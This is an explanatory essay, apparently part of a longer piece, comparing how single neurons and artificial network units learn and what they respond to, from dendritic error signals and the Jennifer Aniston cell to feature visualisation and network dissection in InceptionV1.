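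Neuromodulators such as dopamine and noradrenaline spread to large groups of neurons and affect how readily they fire or how their synapses change during learning. A unit's activation depends only on its input and the weights, but the same picture can evoke different responses from the same neuron when the animal is drowsy and when it is alert. A tuning curve therefore describes a neuron only in the state the animal was in during the measurement. A modeller could supply that state to a network as an extra input, but networks for labelling photographs have no such input.

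### How an error reaches a synapse

Hidden units come to respond to whatever lowers the loss, because backpropagation gives each of them its own error. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the errors of the units that a hidden unit feeds, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of those connections, the hidden unit's error is

e = f′ × (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …)

where f′ is the slope of its activation function at the current total. Take a rectified linear unit that is on, so that the slope is 1, with outgoing weights of 0.5 and −2. If the errors above it are 0.4 and 0.1, its own error is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and its incoming weights should stay as they are. Change the second outgoing weight to −1 and the error becomes 0.1, so they should move. The right change at an incoming connection depends on the exact strength of connections further on.

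A synapse has no obvious access to those strengths, because they belong to synapses on other cells. Chemical synapses also transmit in only one direction, so errors cannot return along the path the activity took. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) calls this the weight transport problem. A separate return path would need synapses that match the forward ones in strength, and *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) finds no biological support for this symmetry. *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (2015) points out that backpropagation also passes two kinds of signal between units, activity and error, while cortical neurons send only spikes. Some information does travel backwards inside a cell. A press release on Newswise (1997) described experiments in which signals about connection strength spread from a neuron's output to its input, but connection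 strength is only half of what the formula needs.

Backpropagation also has a timing problem. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) note in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* that errors become available only after activity has crossed the whole network, and by then the neurons may be responding to something else. For a recurrent network, the algorithm has to replay the activity in reverse order.

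The simplest local alternative is Hebb's rule of 1949, which changes a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it joins. Networks that follow it can store memories and find the main directions of variation in their input, but the rule does not depend on whether the animal's behaviour succeeded. A neuromodulator can supply that information, but it does so slowly and sends nearly the same signal to every synapse it reaches. If synapses had nothing else to guide their changes, the explanation of why hidden units respond as they do would apply only weakly to neurons.

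### An error signal in the apical dendrite

Several models use dendrites to give each neuron its own error signal. In a 2018 model by Sacramento and colleagues, reviewed by von Hünerbein and colleagues, a pyramidal neuron keeps its ordinary input and the feedback from a higher area in separate compartments. The feedback reaches the apical dendrite. Interneurons, which have only local connections, also inhibit this dendrite. They learn to reproduce the activity expected from the higher area, so the excitation and inhibition normally cancel.

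Suppose a cell in the higher area usually fires 10 spikes per second to some input, and the interneurons have learned to cancel exactly that. A teaching signal now pushes the higher cell to 13. The interneurons still cancel 10, and the surplus of 3 raises the voltage in the apical dendrite of the lower cell, which fires slightly more as a result. Each synapse that carries ordinary input then changes in proportion to

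(r − p) × r_in

where r is the cell's actual firing rate, p is the rate that its ordinary input alone would produce, and r_in is the firing rate of the cell on the other side of the synapse. All three quantities are available on the spot.

If the model is right, a recorded firing rate reflects both the feature the neuron represents and a correction to it. An artificial network keeps activations and errors as separate numbers, so researchers don't have to disentangle them when reading its units.

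Models of this kind learned nonlinear classifications in simulations, but they require almost perfect cancellation and input that changes very slowly. They also assume that feedback connections match forward ones, so the weight transport problem reappears. Von Hünerbein and colleagues consider it unclear whether useful errors could pass through more than two areas.

To look for such signals in an animal, an experimenter must know which neurons ought to fire more and which less. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) assigned these roles themselves in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. In each mouse, they picked 8 or 10 pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the midline at the back of the brain, and divided them at random into two equal groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards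 a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse received sugar water if the pattern reached the target angle within 28 seconds. Six mice learned the task, mainly by reducing activity in the second group.

The team measured calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, at two heights on each apendritic dendrite, using the lower site as a proxy for the cell body. They fitted a line relating the sizes of simultaneous events at the two sites. An event above the line meant the dendrite had responded more strongly than activity near the cell body would predict. In the neurons that helped, this amplification was greater while the pattern was moving towards the target than while it was moving away. The neurons that hindered showed the reverse, and the two groups differed in this way in all six mice. A single broadcast signal would have shifted both groups in the same direction.

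The signal was faint in single trials. A classifier using the deviations from the line in the last two seconds of a trial distinguished success from failure with 57 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. When the team activated inhibitory cells in the top layer of the cortex, which act on the apical dendrites, the signals disappeared and learning got worse. The same manipulation also made calcium events less frequent overall, so learning might have got worse because the dendrites lost some other function.

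*Nature* published the study in February 2026. MIT's report on it, *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026), describes the neurons as receiving instructions, but the 2025 preprint leaves open whether the signals change synapses or are part of the ongoing computation, and whether they come from higher areas, neuromodulators or local circuits. The signals also followed the rate of change of the error, whereas those in standard backpropagation follow the error itself. The experiment considerably strengthens the case for neuron-specific teaching signals, but it did not test the exact cancellation on which Sacramento's model depends.

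Other dendritic learning rules require a signal of the cell's output to reach distant synapses. Spikes travelling back from the cell body could provide it. Physiologists also call this back-propagation, but it happens inside one neuron and carries no error. Wong-Campos, Park and Lee (2026) found that the size of these spikes in distal dendrites depends strongly on the cell's recent firing, so the synapses there receive an uneven record of the cell's output.

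### Tuning that changes over days

Engineers normally freeze a network's weights after training. A language model can learn a new task from examples in its input, but this changes only its activations, and the same input will produce the same activations next year. But in several brain regions, the tuning of individual neurons shifts over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays much the same. Physiologists call this representational drift. Where it occurs, a claim such as "this neuron represents that place" is true only for a period, and researchers have to look for whatever stays constant either in the population or in how later stages read it.

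Drift is easy to overestimate because noise and mistaking one cell for another both make tuning look different between sessions. *Existing function in primary visual cortex is not perturbed by new skill* (2022) measured the responses of visual neurons in mice to striped patterns in two sessions before the animals learned to operate a brain-computer interface and in a third session afterwards. The first two sessions served as a control, since differences between them show how much tuning appears to change without training. The new skill did not disturb the existing tuning, although three sessions provide little evidence about change over months.

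Plasticity also complicates ablation. Patel and colleagues contrast the brain's ability to rewire and partly recover from damage with the fixed redundancy of an artificial network. Deleting a unit leaves every other weight unchanged, so the network can be compared directly before and after. A brain tested weeks after an injury may have reorganised.

### What networks do that cells do not

Another difference, weight sharing, comes from engineering. In a 224-by-224-pixel color image, a convolutional unit with a three-by-three patch fits in 49,284 positions, and all its copies share the same 27 weights and bias. Separate neurons at each position would need about 1.4 million adjustable numbers in total, and no known mechanism keeps the synapses of thousands of different cells equal while they learn. Neurons covering different parts of the visual field may still come to resemble one another, because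 edges and textures are much alike everywhere. But testing one copy of a unit shows how every other copy would respond to the same patch, whereas researchers have to record from neurons at different positions to find out how similar they are.

A transformer applies each feed-forward unit at every token, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives the unit 1,000 activations. These differ from a recording of one neuron over time. A neuron is a single cell whose past affects its next response, while the unit retains nothing from one token to the next, and the model can compute all 1,000 activations at once when it reads a prompt. The unit also has no single response to the text until someone decides whether to use the highest activation, the average or the last.

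Attention has no obvious counterpart in a single cell. For each token the network computes one vector, a query, to compare with another vector, a key, from every token it may draw on. The product of query and key is a score s, and the share of information taken from token j is

e^(s_j) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Leaving out a scaling factor, two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 receive attention shares of 0.88 and 0.12. Rewording the sentence changes these shares, although every trained weight stays the same. In y = f(w·x + b), the connections are fixed while the input varies, but in attention the input sets the strength of the connection. A circuit of many neurons might approximate this, but each share belongs to a pair of tokens, so it has no tuning in the sense that a neuron does.

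### Crick's criticism and the reply

Francis Crick attacked the comparison in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989). *Brain-inspired Computational Intelligence via Predictive Coding* (2023) traces the debate over backpropagation's plausibility to him. Montague and Sejnowski (1994) cite him among those who had pointed out that many networks with impressive abilities were not good models of the vertebrate brain. They agreed, but replied that such networks can still show what information a task requires. But Crick also saw promise in the research. In an interview on Web of Stories, he said that parallel distributed processing, the network approach of the 1980s, was more brain-like than conventional computing and likely to become more useful, though nobody could be sure.

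Some of the differences shrink if a unit stands for something other than a cell. A unit may model a firing rate without modeling individual spikes. It may also model a group of neurons, as in the equations of von Hünerbein and colleagues, where each variable can describe either one neuron or a population. Averaging 100 similar cells with independent noise reduces that noise to a tenth, and a group containing both excitatory and inhibitory cells can have outgoing effects of either sign. But if units represent groups, we should no longer expect one unit to match one neuron.

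A broader defence is that a model can be right at one level of description without describing the others. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, observes that scientists explain particular phenomena rather than whole objects. A network might therefore help explain how animals recognise objects without explaining ion channels.

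Whittington and Dorrell develop this defence by separating biological details that constrain the brain's choice of procedure from those that only serve whatever procedure it uses. A computer's finite memory, for example, limits which programs it can run, while the chemical treatment of its silicon is vital but rules out no program. They point to successful models of how animals track their heading and of how dopamine neurons signal reward. These models consist of point neurons and synaptic weights, with no spike timing, Dale's principle or dendrites. If pressed, Whittington and Dorrell would say that spiking, dendrites and plasticity rules usually matter less to the choice of procedure, though they grant exceptions, including neurons that compute with spike times. Their account of tuning relies heavily on two simple constraints, that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses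 energy. They admit that their thesis is far from substantiated, particularly for vision, where researchers often do not know the procedure or even the task.

Whittington and Dorrell set aside how synapses learn, so their position conflicts less than it seems to with von Hünerbein and colleagues' argument that dendrites are necessary. A trained network could be a fair model of what neurons respond to even if it is a poor model of how they came to respond that way. Crick's objection to backpropagation would then stand, but comparing the network's responses with those of neurons could still be useful.

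Defenders of any model could use the appeal to levels to excuse each failure afterwards by assigning it to another level, so they need to say beforehand which details should make no difference. Researchers could then train pairs of networks that differ in one detail, such as Dale's principle, and compare how well they predict responses to new stimuli and the effects of silencing cells. If the added detail improves neither prediction, leaving it out was justified for that purpose. Researchers could test spike timing more directly in the animal by shifting the spikes while preserving their number and seeing whether behaviour changes. For learning, the decisive experiment would measure dendritic signals and the strength of individual synapses in the same neurons, in more than one brain area, to find out whether the signals predict changes in synaptic strength. It would also redirect the signals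 to the wrong neurons while keeping total dendritic activity constant, so that a general loss of activity could not explain a failure to learn.

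## What do single neurons in brains respond to?

To find out what a neuron responds to, a physiologist lowers a thin metal electrode into the brain until its tip is close enough to a cell to pick up the cell's spikes. The tip usually stays outside the cell and often picks up several neighbours at once, so the next step is to work out which spikes came from which cell. This step, spike sorting, is possible because one neuron's spikes have a fairly constant height and shape at the electrode. Software groups the spikes that look alike, and their timing provides a check: a group with many gaps shorter than a neuron's recovery time of about a millisecond must mix several cells. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, accepted a group as one neuron only if, among other tests, fewer than 1 per cent of the gaps were under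 3 milliseconds. (Physiologists call such a neuron a "single unit" and a mixed group a "multi-unit", but both are recordings of cells.)

The experimenter then presents every stimulus several times. A raster plot shows each presentation as a row of ticks, one for each spike, with the rows aligned to the moment the stimulus appeared. Adding up the rows gives a histogram of firing over time. Counting the spikes in a fixed window after each stimulus gives the neuron's tuning.

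### From edges to faces

In 1958 Hubel and Wiesel were showing spots of light to a cat while listening to its visual cortex over a loudspeaker, but the neurons did not fire. *The life of the cortical column* recounts how one cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun" as they inserted a slide with a black dot into the projector. The cell had responded to the moving shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot.

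Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, recorded from 303 neurons in 40 anaesthetised cats and classed 233 of them as simple cells. A simple cell's receptive field has excitatory strips, where light raises the cell's firing, next to inhibitory strips, where light lowers it. The best stationary stimulus is a slit or edge that lights the excitatory part of the field but not the inhibitory part. For cells with a narrow central strip, turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

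An artificial unit with suitable weights behaves much like a simple cell. For example, a unit might give three parallel strips the weights −1, 2 and −1. A slit of light on the centre strip then produces a total of 2. Light across all three strips produces −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and so does a slit turned at right angles, because it covers a third of each strip. Simple cells also barely responded to diffuse light.

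The other 70 neurons, the complex cells, do not fit this scheme. One of them responded to a narrow horizontal slit anywhere in the lower half of its receptive field, but its response fell off rapidly as the slit widened. No single weighted sum of brightness can describe this cell, because if a narrow slit at either of two heights raises the sum, a slit that covers both must raise it further. The count of 70 may be too low, because Hubel and Wiesel tested half of their simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and thought further study might have shown some of them to be complex.

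From the primary visual cortex, signals pass through several areas, including one called V4, to the inferotemporal cortex, which monkeys and people need for recognising objects. Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, showed 366 closed shapes to two macaques and reported on 109 V4 neurons. They described each piece of a shape's outline by two numbers. Its curvature c runs from −1 for a sharp notch to 1 for a sharp point, and its position θ is an angle around the centre of the shape. The predicted response to a piece is

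k · e^(−(c − c₀)²/2σ_c² − (θ − θ₀)²/2σ_θ²)

where c₀ and θ₀ are the neuron's best curvature and position, σ_c and σ_θ set how fast the response falls away from them, and k is the largest response. The prediction for a whole shape is the highest value that any of its pieces produces.

One neuron responded best to a sharp point at the bottom left, with c₀ = 1, θ₀ ≈ 230 degrees and σ_θ ≈ 27 degrees. A point 27 degrees away from the best position should evoke 61 per cent of the largest response, and one 54 degrees away 14 per cent. Crescents, triangles and teardrops all made this neuron respond if they had such a point. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.70, and it rose to 0.82 when the model included the curvature on either side of the point. For the typical neuron, the fuller model's correlation was only 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in its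 responses. Some of the rest is noise, since most neurons were tested with each shape only five times, but "curvature at a position" is an incomplete description of a V4 neuron.

Many neurons in the inferotemporal cortex respond much more to faces than to anything else. They cluster in small regions called face patches, which researchers find by scanning the animal's brain before inserting electrodes. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) measured this preference in two macaques with the index (F − N)/(F + N), where F is the response to faces and N is the response to other images. The index averaged 0.63 in one animal and 0.64 in the other. An index of 0.63 means faces evoked about 4.4 times the response to other images. The neurons also fired when the context merely implied a face.

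The name "face cell" doesn't specify which property of a face the neuron responds to. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between photographs of different monkeys, and found that neurons thought to encode identity responded mainly to individual features and hardly at all to particular combinations. Earlier work, reviewed in *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain*, had found face cells that responded only when the features were in the correct arrangement. The review also describes each face cell as responding to different faces to different degrees, so identifying a person takes several cells. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) cautions that the biases of human perception affect any label for what a neuron responds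 to. According to *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026), a central debate in the field is still whether these neurons rely on mechanisms specific to faces or on ones that serve all objects.

### The "Jennifer Aniston" cell

The visual pathway sends signals to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming lasting memories. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes there to find where a patient's epileptic seizures begin, and fine wires at the tips can record single neurons. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from eight such patients in 21 sessions of about half an hour. They obtained 993 signals, of which 343 came from single neurons and 650 combined the activity of several neurons.

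In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. The team quickly analysed the results, then returned with three to eight different pictures of each person, landmark, animal or object that had evoked a response. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it contained a face.

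A signal counted as responding to a picture if its median number of spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded its average before the pictures by five standard deviations. By this criterion, 132 of the 993 signals responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded to an average of 2.8 per cent of the pictures.

The team tested whether a neuron responded to a person rather than to one photograph by calculating how well its spike counts separated all the pictures of that person from the rest. They used the area under the curve, the same measure Beniaguev and colleagues used for predicted spikes, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures and called a response invariant if the area was larger for the real set than for every random set. Fifty-one signals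 had invariant responses, with a median area of 0.94. Of these, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food.

The test is slightly biased towards the real set, because the team applied it only to people or things that had already evoked a response. But if one picture out of seven outranked everything else and the other six were ranked at random, the area would be (1 + 6 × 0.5)/7, or about 0.57, so this bias can't explain a median of 0.94.

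The most famous of these neurons was in one patient's left hippocampus. It fired to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, averaging 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and was nearly silent for most of the other 80 pictures. The area under its ROC curve was 1.00. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry dressed as Catwoman and her written name. The name shares no visual features with the photographs, so the neuron must have responded to something more abstract. But only eight of the 132 responsive signals were selective for both a person and their name.

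The famous Jennifer Aniston neuron also fired to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the idea of one neuron per concept. Eight of the 51 invariant signals responded to two different people or things, and the sessions tested only a tiny fraction of what a person can recognise. The team also argued that if each neuron responded to only one picture, they would have been very unlikely to find it so quickly.

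They also did not show that the patient needed the neuron to recognise Aniston. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures, which suggests that neurons there have a role in memory rather than perception. The neurons' activity also depends on what the person is doing. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) describes 61 such neurons in 12 patients. Thirty-three also fired to other pictures, after a delay, when the task required comparing the picture with the neuron's usual concept.

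### How many neurons respond to one concept?

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), estimated a, the fraction of all the things a person can recognise to which a neuron responds. A neuron reserved for one of 20,000 things would have an a of 0.005 per cent. If a neuron responds to s out of S pictures, the probability of that result is proportional to

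a^s · (1 − a)^(S − s)

If every value of a, the fraction of things a neuron responds to, was equally likely before the recording, its expected value after the neuron responds to s of S pictures is (s + 1)/(S + 2). For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, that is 2/102, or about 2 per cent, which would be nearly 400 things out of 20,000. A single recording of this length therefore cannot show that a neuron responds to only one concept.

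Waydo and colleagues pooled 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients, including neurons that never responded. Their mean estimate of the share of neurons that respond to a typical picture was 0.54 per cent with a response threshold of five standard deviations, and 1.2 per cent with a threshold of three. They assumed the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so 0.54 per cent is about 5 million. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron responds to 50 to 150 of them.

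If each concept had only one neuron, the original discovery would have been almost impossible. With one neuron among a billion for each of 88 pictures, a session that recorded 42 neurons would have about a four in a million chance of including any of them. If each concept instead had many neurons, but each neuron responded to only one of 10,000 concepts, a session would yield an average of 42 × 88/10,000, or about 0.4 responsive neurons. The actual sessions yielded an average of 7.9.

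The estimate relies on some doubtful assumptions. One is that every neuron has the same a, which predicts 15.9 responsive neurons in a typical session, twice as many as the team found. The predicted number of effective pictures, 17.9, is much closer to the actual 16.4. Responses were therefore concentrated in fewer neurons than the model predicts, and a probably varies from cell to cell. Electrodes also miss silent neurons, and the patients saw mostly familiar things, so Waydo and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound. They also suggest that the neurons might signal whether something is familiar or recent. In that case, each neuron might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things currently tracked in memory, but a picture would still activate millions of neurons. The evidence for many neurons per concept is therefore stronger than the evidence for many concepts per neuron.

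### Neurons tuned to location

Quian Quiroga and colleagues compared their neurons with place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. To map this firing, experimenters let a rat wander, split the floor into small squares, and divide the number of spikes in each square by the time the rat spent there. The map shows a patch of high firing, called the place field, which the rat can enter from different directions and with different things in view. The rat's location explains the firing, and no single sense organ detects location.

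People also have neurons that respond to particular places. *A theory of the brain* describes an experiment in which epilepsy patients played a taxi-driving game. Some hippocampal neurons responded to particular locations in the virtual town, while neurons in the neighbouring parahippocampal region responded to views of particular landmarks. Science in the Classroom's *The original GPS* summarises a 2013 study that also found place-responsive cells in patients navigating a virtual environment.

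Grid cells are found in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each fires when the animal is at any of many locations, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor even though nothing in the room marks them. It takes several grid cells with different spacings to indicate where the animal is. Suppose one cell fires every 30 centimetres along a straight track and another every 50, both starting from the same end. They fire together only every 150 centimetres, so the pair rules out most of the positions that either would allow alone. An experimenter who held the animal still and showed it pictures could miss this pattern entirely.

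### Words

Physiologists can study language only in people, and they have recorded from human neurons during speech for decades. *Human Temporal Cortical Single Neuron Activity during Language* (Ojemann, 2013) reviews recordings from patients who named objects and read words while awake during epilepsy surgery. The proportion of temporal-lobe neurons that changed their activity was similar in the two hemispheres, although language usually depends more on the left. Many of the changes seemed to reflect learning and remembering words, so a neuron's response during a language task may not be related to language itself.

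Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded from about 300 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of ten surgical patients who listened to speech. Some neurons responded selectively to words with related meanings, and their response to a word depended on the sentence it appeared in. They are harder to characterise than the Aniston cell, because a list of the words a neuron responded to would not predict its response to the same words in new sentences.

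Neurons in the same region also take part in speaking. *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* (2024) used Neuropixels, thin probes with many recording sites along their length, to sample neurons at different depths of the cortex at once. Before a person spoke, some neurons carried information about the order of the sounds in the planned word and how those sounds were divided into syllables. Researchers could predict parts of the upcoming word from this activity.

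### Barlow's doctrine and the population view

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a neuron doctrine for perception, which holds that what we perceive should be explained by the activity of individual neurons. He claimed that few neurons are active at the upper levels of the hierarchy, and that "each of these says a lot when it is active" (quoted by Waydo and colleagues). His idea is easily confused with the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, which the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin imagined in the 1960s. Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, distinguishes the two and calls Barlow's neurons "cardinal" cells. In Barlow's scheme, a small group of these cells represents a scene together.

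On the population view, the pattern across many neurons represents the object, and one neuron's response may mean little without the others. A hundred neurons can represent only 100 objects if each neuron is reserved for one, but they can form about 75 million different sets of five. Patterns become ambiguous when two objects are present at once. Two sets with no neurons in common activate ten neurons, which contain 252 possible sets of five, so later stages could not identify the two objects from the active neurons alone.

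The pattern of activity across many neurons carries information about the category of a picture. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 signals from the medial temporal lobes of 25 patients, who saw ten pictures from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the activity patterns for some pictures could identify the category of new ones. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) analysed 721 hippocampal neurons from 24 people and also found that many neurons contributed to each category.

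These results do not refute Barlow, because a classifier given thousands of neurons will use whatever helps, including information that the brain ignores. A later stage of processing could read selective neurons more easily than a diffuse pattern. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, researchers could tell from these neurons which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which picture of that person. *An extension of the localist representation theory* goes further than Barlow and argues that grandmother cells are widespread. One of its examples counts against the strictest version of that claim, because a neuron that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name also responded, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

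The answer also depends on the brain area. Waydo and colleagues estimate that a neuron in the human medial temporal lobe responds to about half a per cent of stimuli, and they cite a mean of about 33 per cent for part of the monkey's temporal cortex. A neuron that responds to a third of stimuli cannot identify any one of them by itself, so Barlow's description fits the medial temporal lobe much better. Mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to combinations of task variables, further supports the population view in other regions.

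### How selection exaggerates selectivity

Experimenters never test a random sample of neurons with a random sample of stimuli. Electrodes detect only cells that fire, and spike sorting needs enough spikes from a cell to recognise their shape. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* (2021) calculated that the number of neurons found per probe in mouse visual cortex implied a density of about 42,000 per cubic millimetre, whereas the known density of excitatory cells is about 90,000. Advancing a single electrode until a cell fires vigorously increases the bias towards active cells. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* cites a suggestion that over 90 per cent of cortical neurons are silent, though the true proportion is uncertain.

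If the experimenter also shows a favourite stimulus while searching for neurons, the sample comes to consist largely of what *More than expected* (2024) calls "user-preferred neurons". Some experimenters select neurons deliberately. Pasupathy and Connor isolated 409 neurons in V4, chose 222 that responded well to curves, angles and similar shapes, and reported on the 109 for which they completed at least three rounds of testing. They often passed over cells that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar. Their results describe how those 109 neurons respond to complex shapes, but don't show what share of V4 neurons respond this way.

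A limited set of stimuli can mislead researchers about what a neuron responds to, even if they chose the neuron at random. *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles* gives the example of an artificial unit that responds to trucks. When the pictures included trucks, the category "truck" explained 61 per cent of the variation in the unit's responses. When they didn't, the category "car" explained 30 per cent. A physiologist who showed no trucks would have wrongly concluded, from a statistically sound result, that the unit was selective for cars.

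Choosing the best stimulus after seeing the responses adds another error. Suppose a neuron fires an average of two spikes to every picture, with Poisson variation, so it has no selectivity. If it is shown 90 pictures six times each, the average count will by chance be about 3.6 for the best picture and 0.7 for the worst. The index that divides their difference by their sum will then be about 0.65. Choosing the best and worst pictures from half of the trials and measuring the responses in the other half would bring the index to about zero. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had a safeguard of this kind, because they chose the people to picture in a screening session and tested the neurons with several pictures of each person in a later session.

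Some findings have held up under less selective sampling. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* uses single-electrode recordings to estimate that about 75 per cent of neurons in the upper and middle layers of a monkey's primary visual cortex are sharply tuned to orientation. Permanently implanted arrays, which record whatever neurons are nearby, gave a consistent proportion in the upper layers. Hubel and Wiesel's finding that neurons there respond to edges is therefore not an artefact of using edges to search for them, though array recordings miss neurons that never fired.

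## What do single units in artificial networks respond to?

The computer that runs a network can store the activation of every unit for every input, including units that stay at zero, so studying a unit requires no electrodes or spike sorting. Researchers still have to choose the inputs, as physiologists do, and turn the responses into a description such as "responds to curves". Most descriptions of units in image networks come from three methods.

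### Strongest inputs, optimised inputs and labelled concepts

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of pictures through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential version from 2015, in which raters looked at the top 60 pictures for each unit and a unit counted as an object detector if more than 75 per cent of them showed the same thing. This method can mislead because the pictures may share more than one property. For example, many of the top pictures for one unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, are of clocks. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the unit responds to curves, which clocks also have.

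Feature visualisation constructs an input instead of searching for one. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace it to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed describing a unit by the input

x* = the x that maximises h(x), with ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the unit's activation and ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. Fixing the length at ρ prevents the activation from rising just because the whole picture gets more intense. For a unit in the first layer, the answer is a picture of its own weights. The unit with weights −1, 2 and −1 on three parallel strips has its maximum, for ρ = 1, at about (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41), a bright strip between two dark ones. Deeper units have no such shortcut, so researchers use gradient ascent. They start from random noise, use backpropagation to find how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, adjust the pixels accordingly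 and repeat. The weights never change. Left to itself the procedure often produces noise that means nothing to a person, so later versions restrict it to smoother or more realistic pictures.

Both methods leave a person to name what the pictures have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming. They assembled pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel, and compared each unit with more than a thousand of these concepts. A unit counts as active wherever it exceeds a threshold that it passes at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole collection. If M is the area where the unit is active and L is the area labelled with the concept, the score is the intersection over union,

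IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

with the sums running over the pictures. Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, labelled lamps cover 8,000, and the two areas share 1,000. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels, and the score is 1,000/12,000, or about 0.08. Bau and colleagues set the bar at 0.04, so this unit is a lamp detector, although four-fifths of its active area lies outside any lamp and it covers only an eighth of the lamps.

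That cutoff is lower than the word "detector" suggests, but well above chance. If a concept covered 0.5 per cent of all pixels and the unit's activity were placed at random, the expected score would be about 0.0025. The method also limits how high common concepts can score. A concept that fills 10 per cent of the pixels can never score above 0.05, because the unit is active on at most a twentieth of that area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that labelled regions and activations match only to 30 per cent. For common concepts, the activation threshold causes some of that shortfall.

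Bau and colleagues also tested whether arbitrary combinations of units would detect concepts as well as single units do. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and replaced them with random mixtures of those units that preserved all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, so the labels depend on looking at single units.

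### Edges and curves in InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, sorted the network's first 1,056 units, each a whole channel, into families. Most units in the first layer (85 per cent, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed) respond either to a contrast between two colours or to an edge at a particular angle. The edge units are Gabor filters, which have alternating stripes of positive and negative weights, and they resemble the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. The same two kinds of unit dominated the first layer of every vision model the team had examined.

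Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights, and the second layer combines them. For example, the unit with weights −1, 2 and −1 might have a partner with weights 1, −2 and 1, both rectified. A bright strip on a dark background gives activations of 2 and 0, and a dark strip on a bright background gives 0 and 2. A second-layer unit that adds the two activations responds equally to both pictures. Some units of this kind also keep responding when the edge shifts slightly, much as complex cells do.

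About a quarter of the units in the third layer respond to longer lines. The fifth layer has families of units for curves, circles, spirals, the boundaries of objects and small heads, along with many units that the team could not describe simply. The team sorted the units by eye and had little confidence in some of the families. Network dissection sometimes gave a different result. For example, its best-scoring label for one fifth-layer unit was "cat", but to the team the unit appeared to respond to whiskers pointing left.

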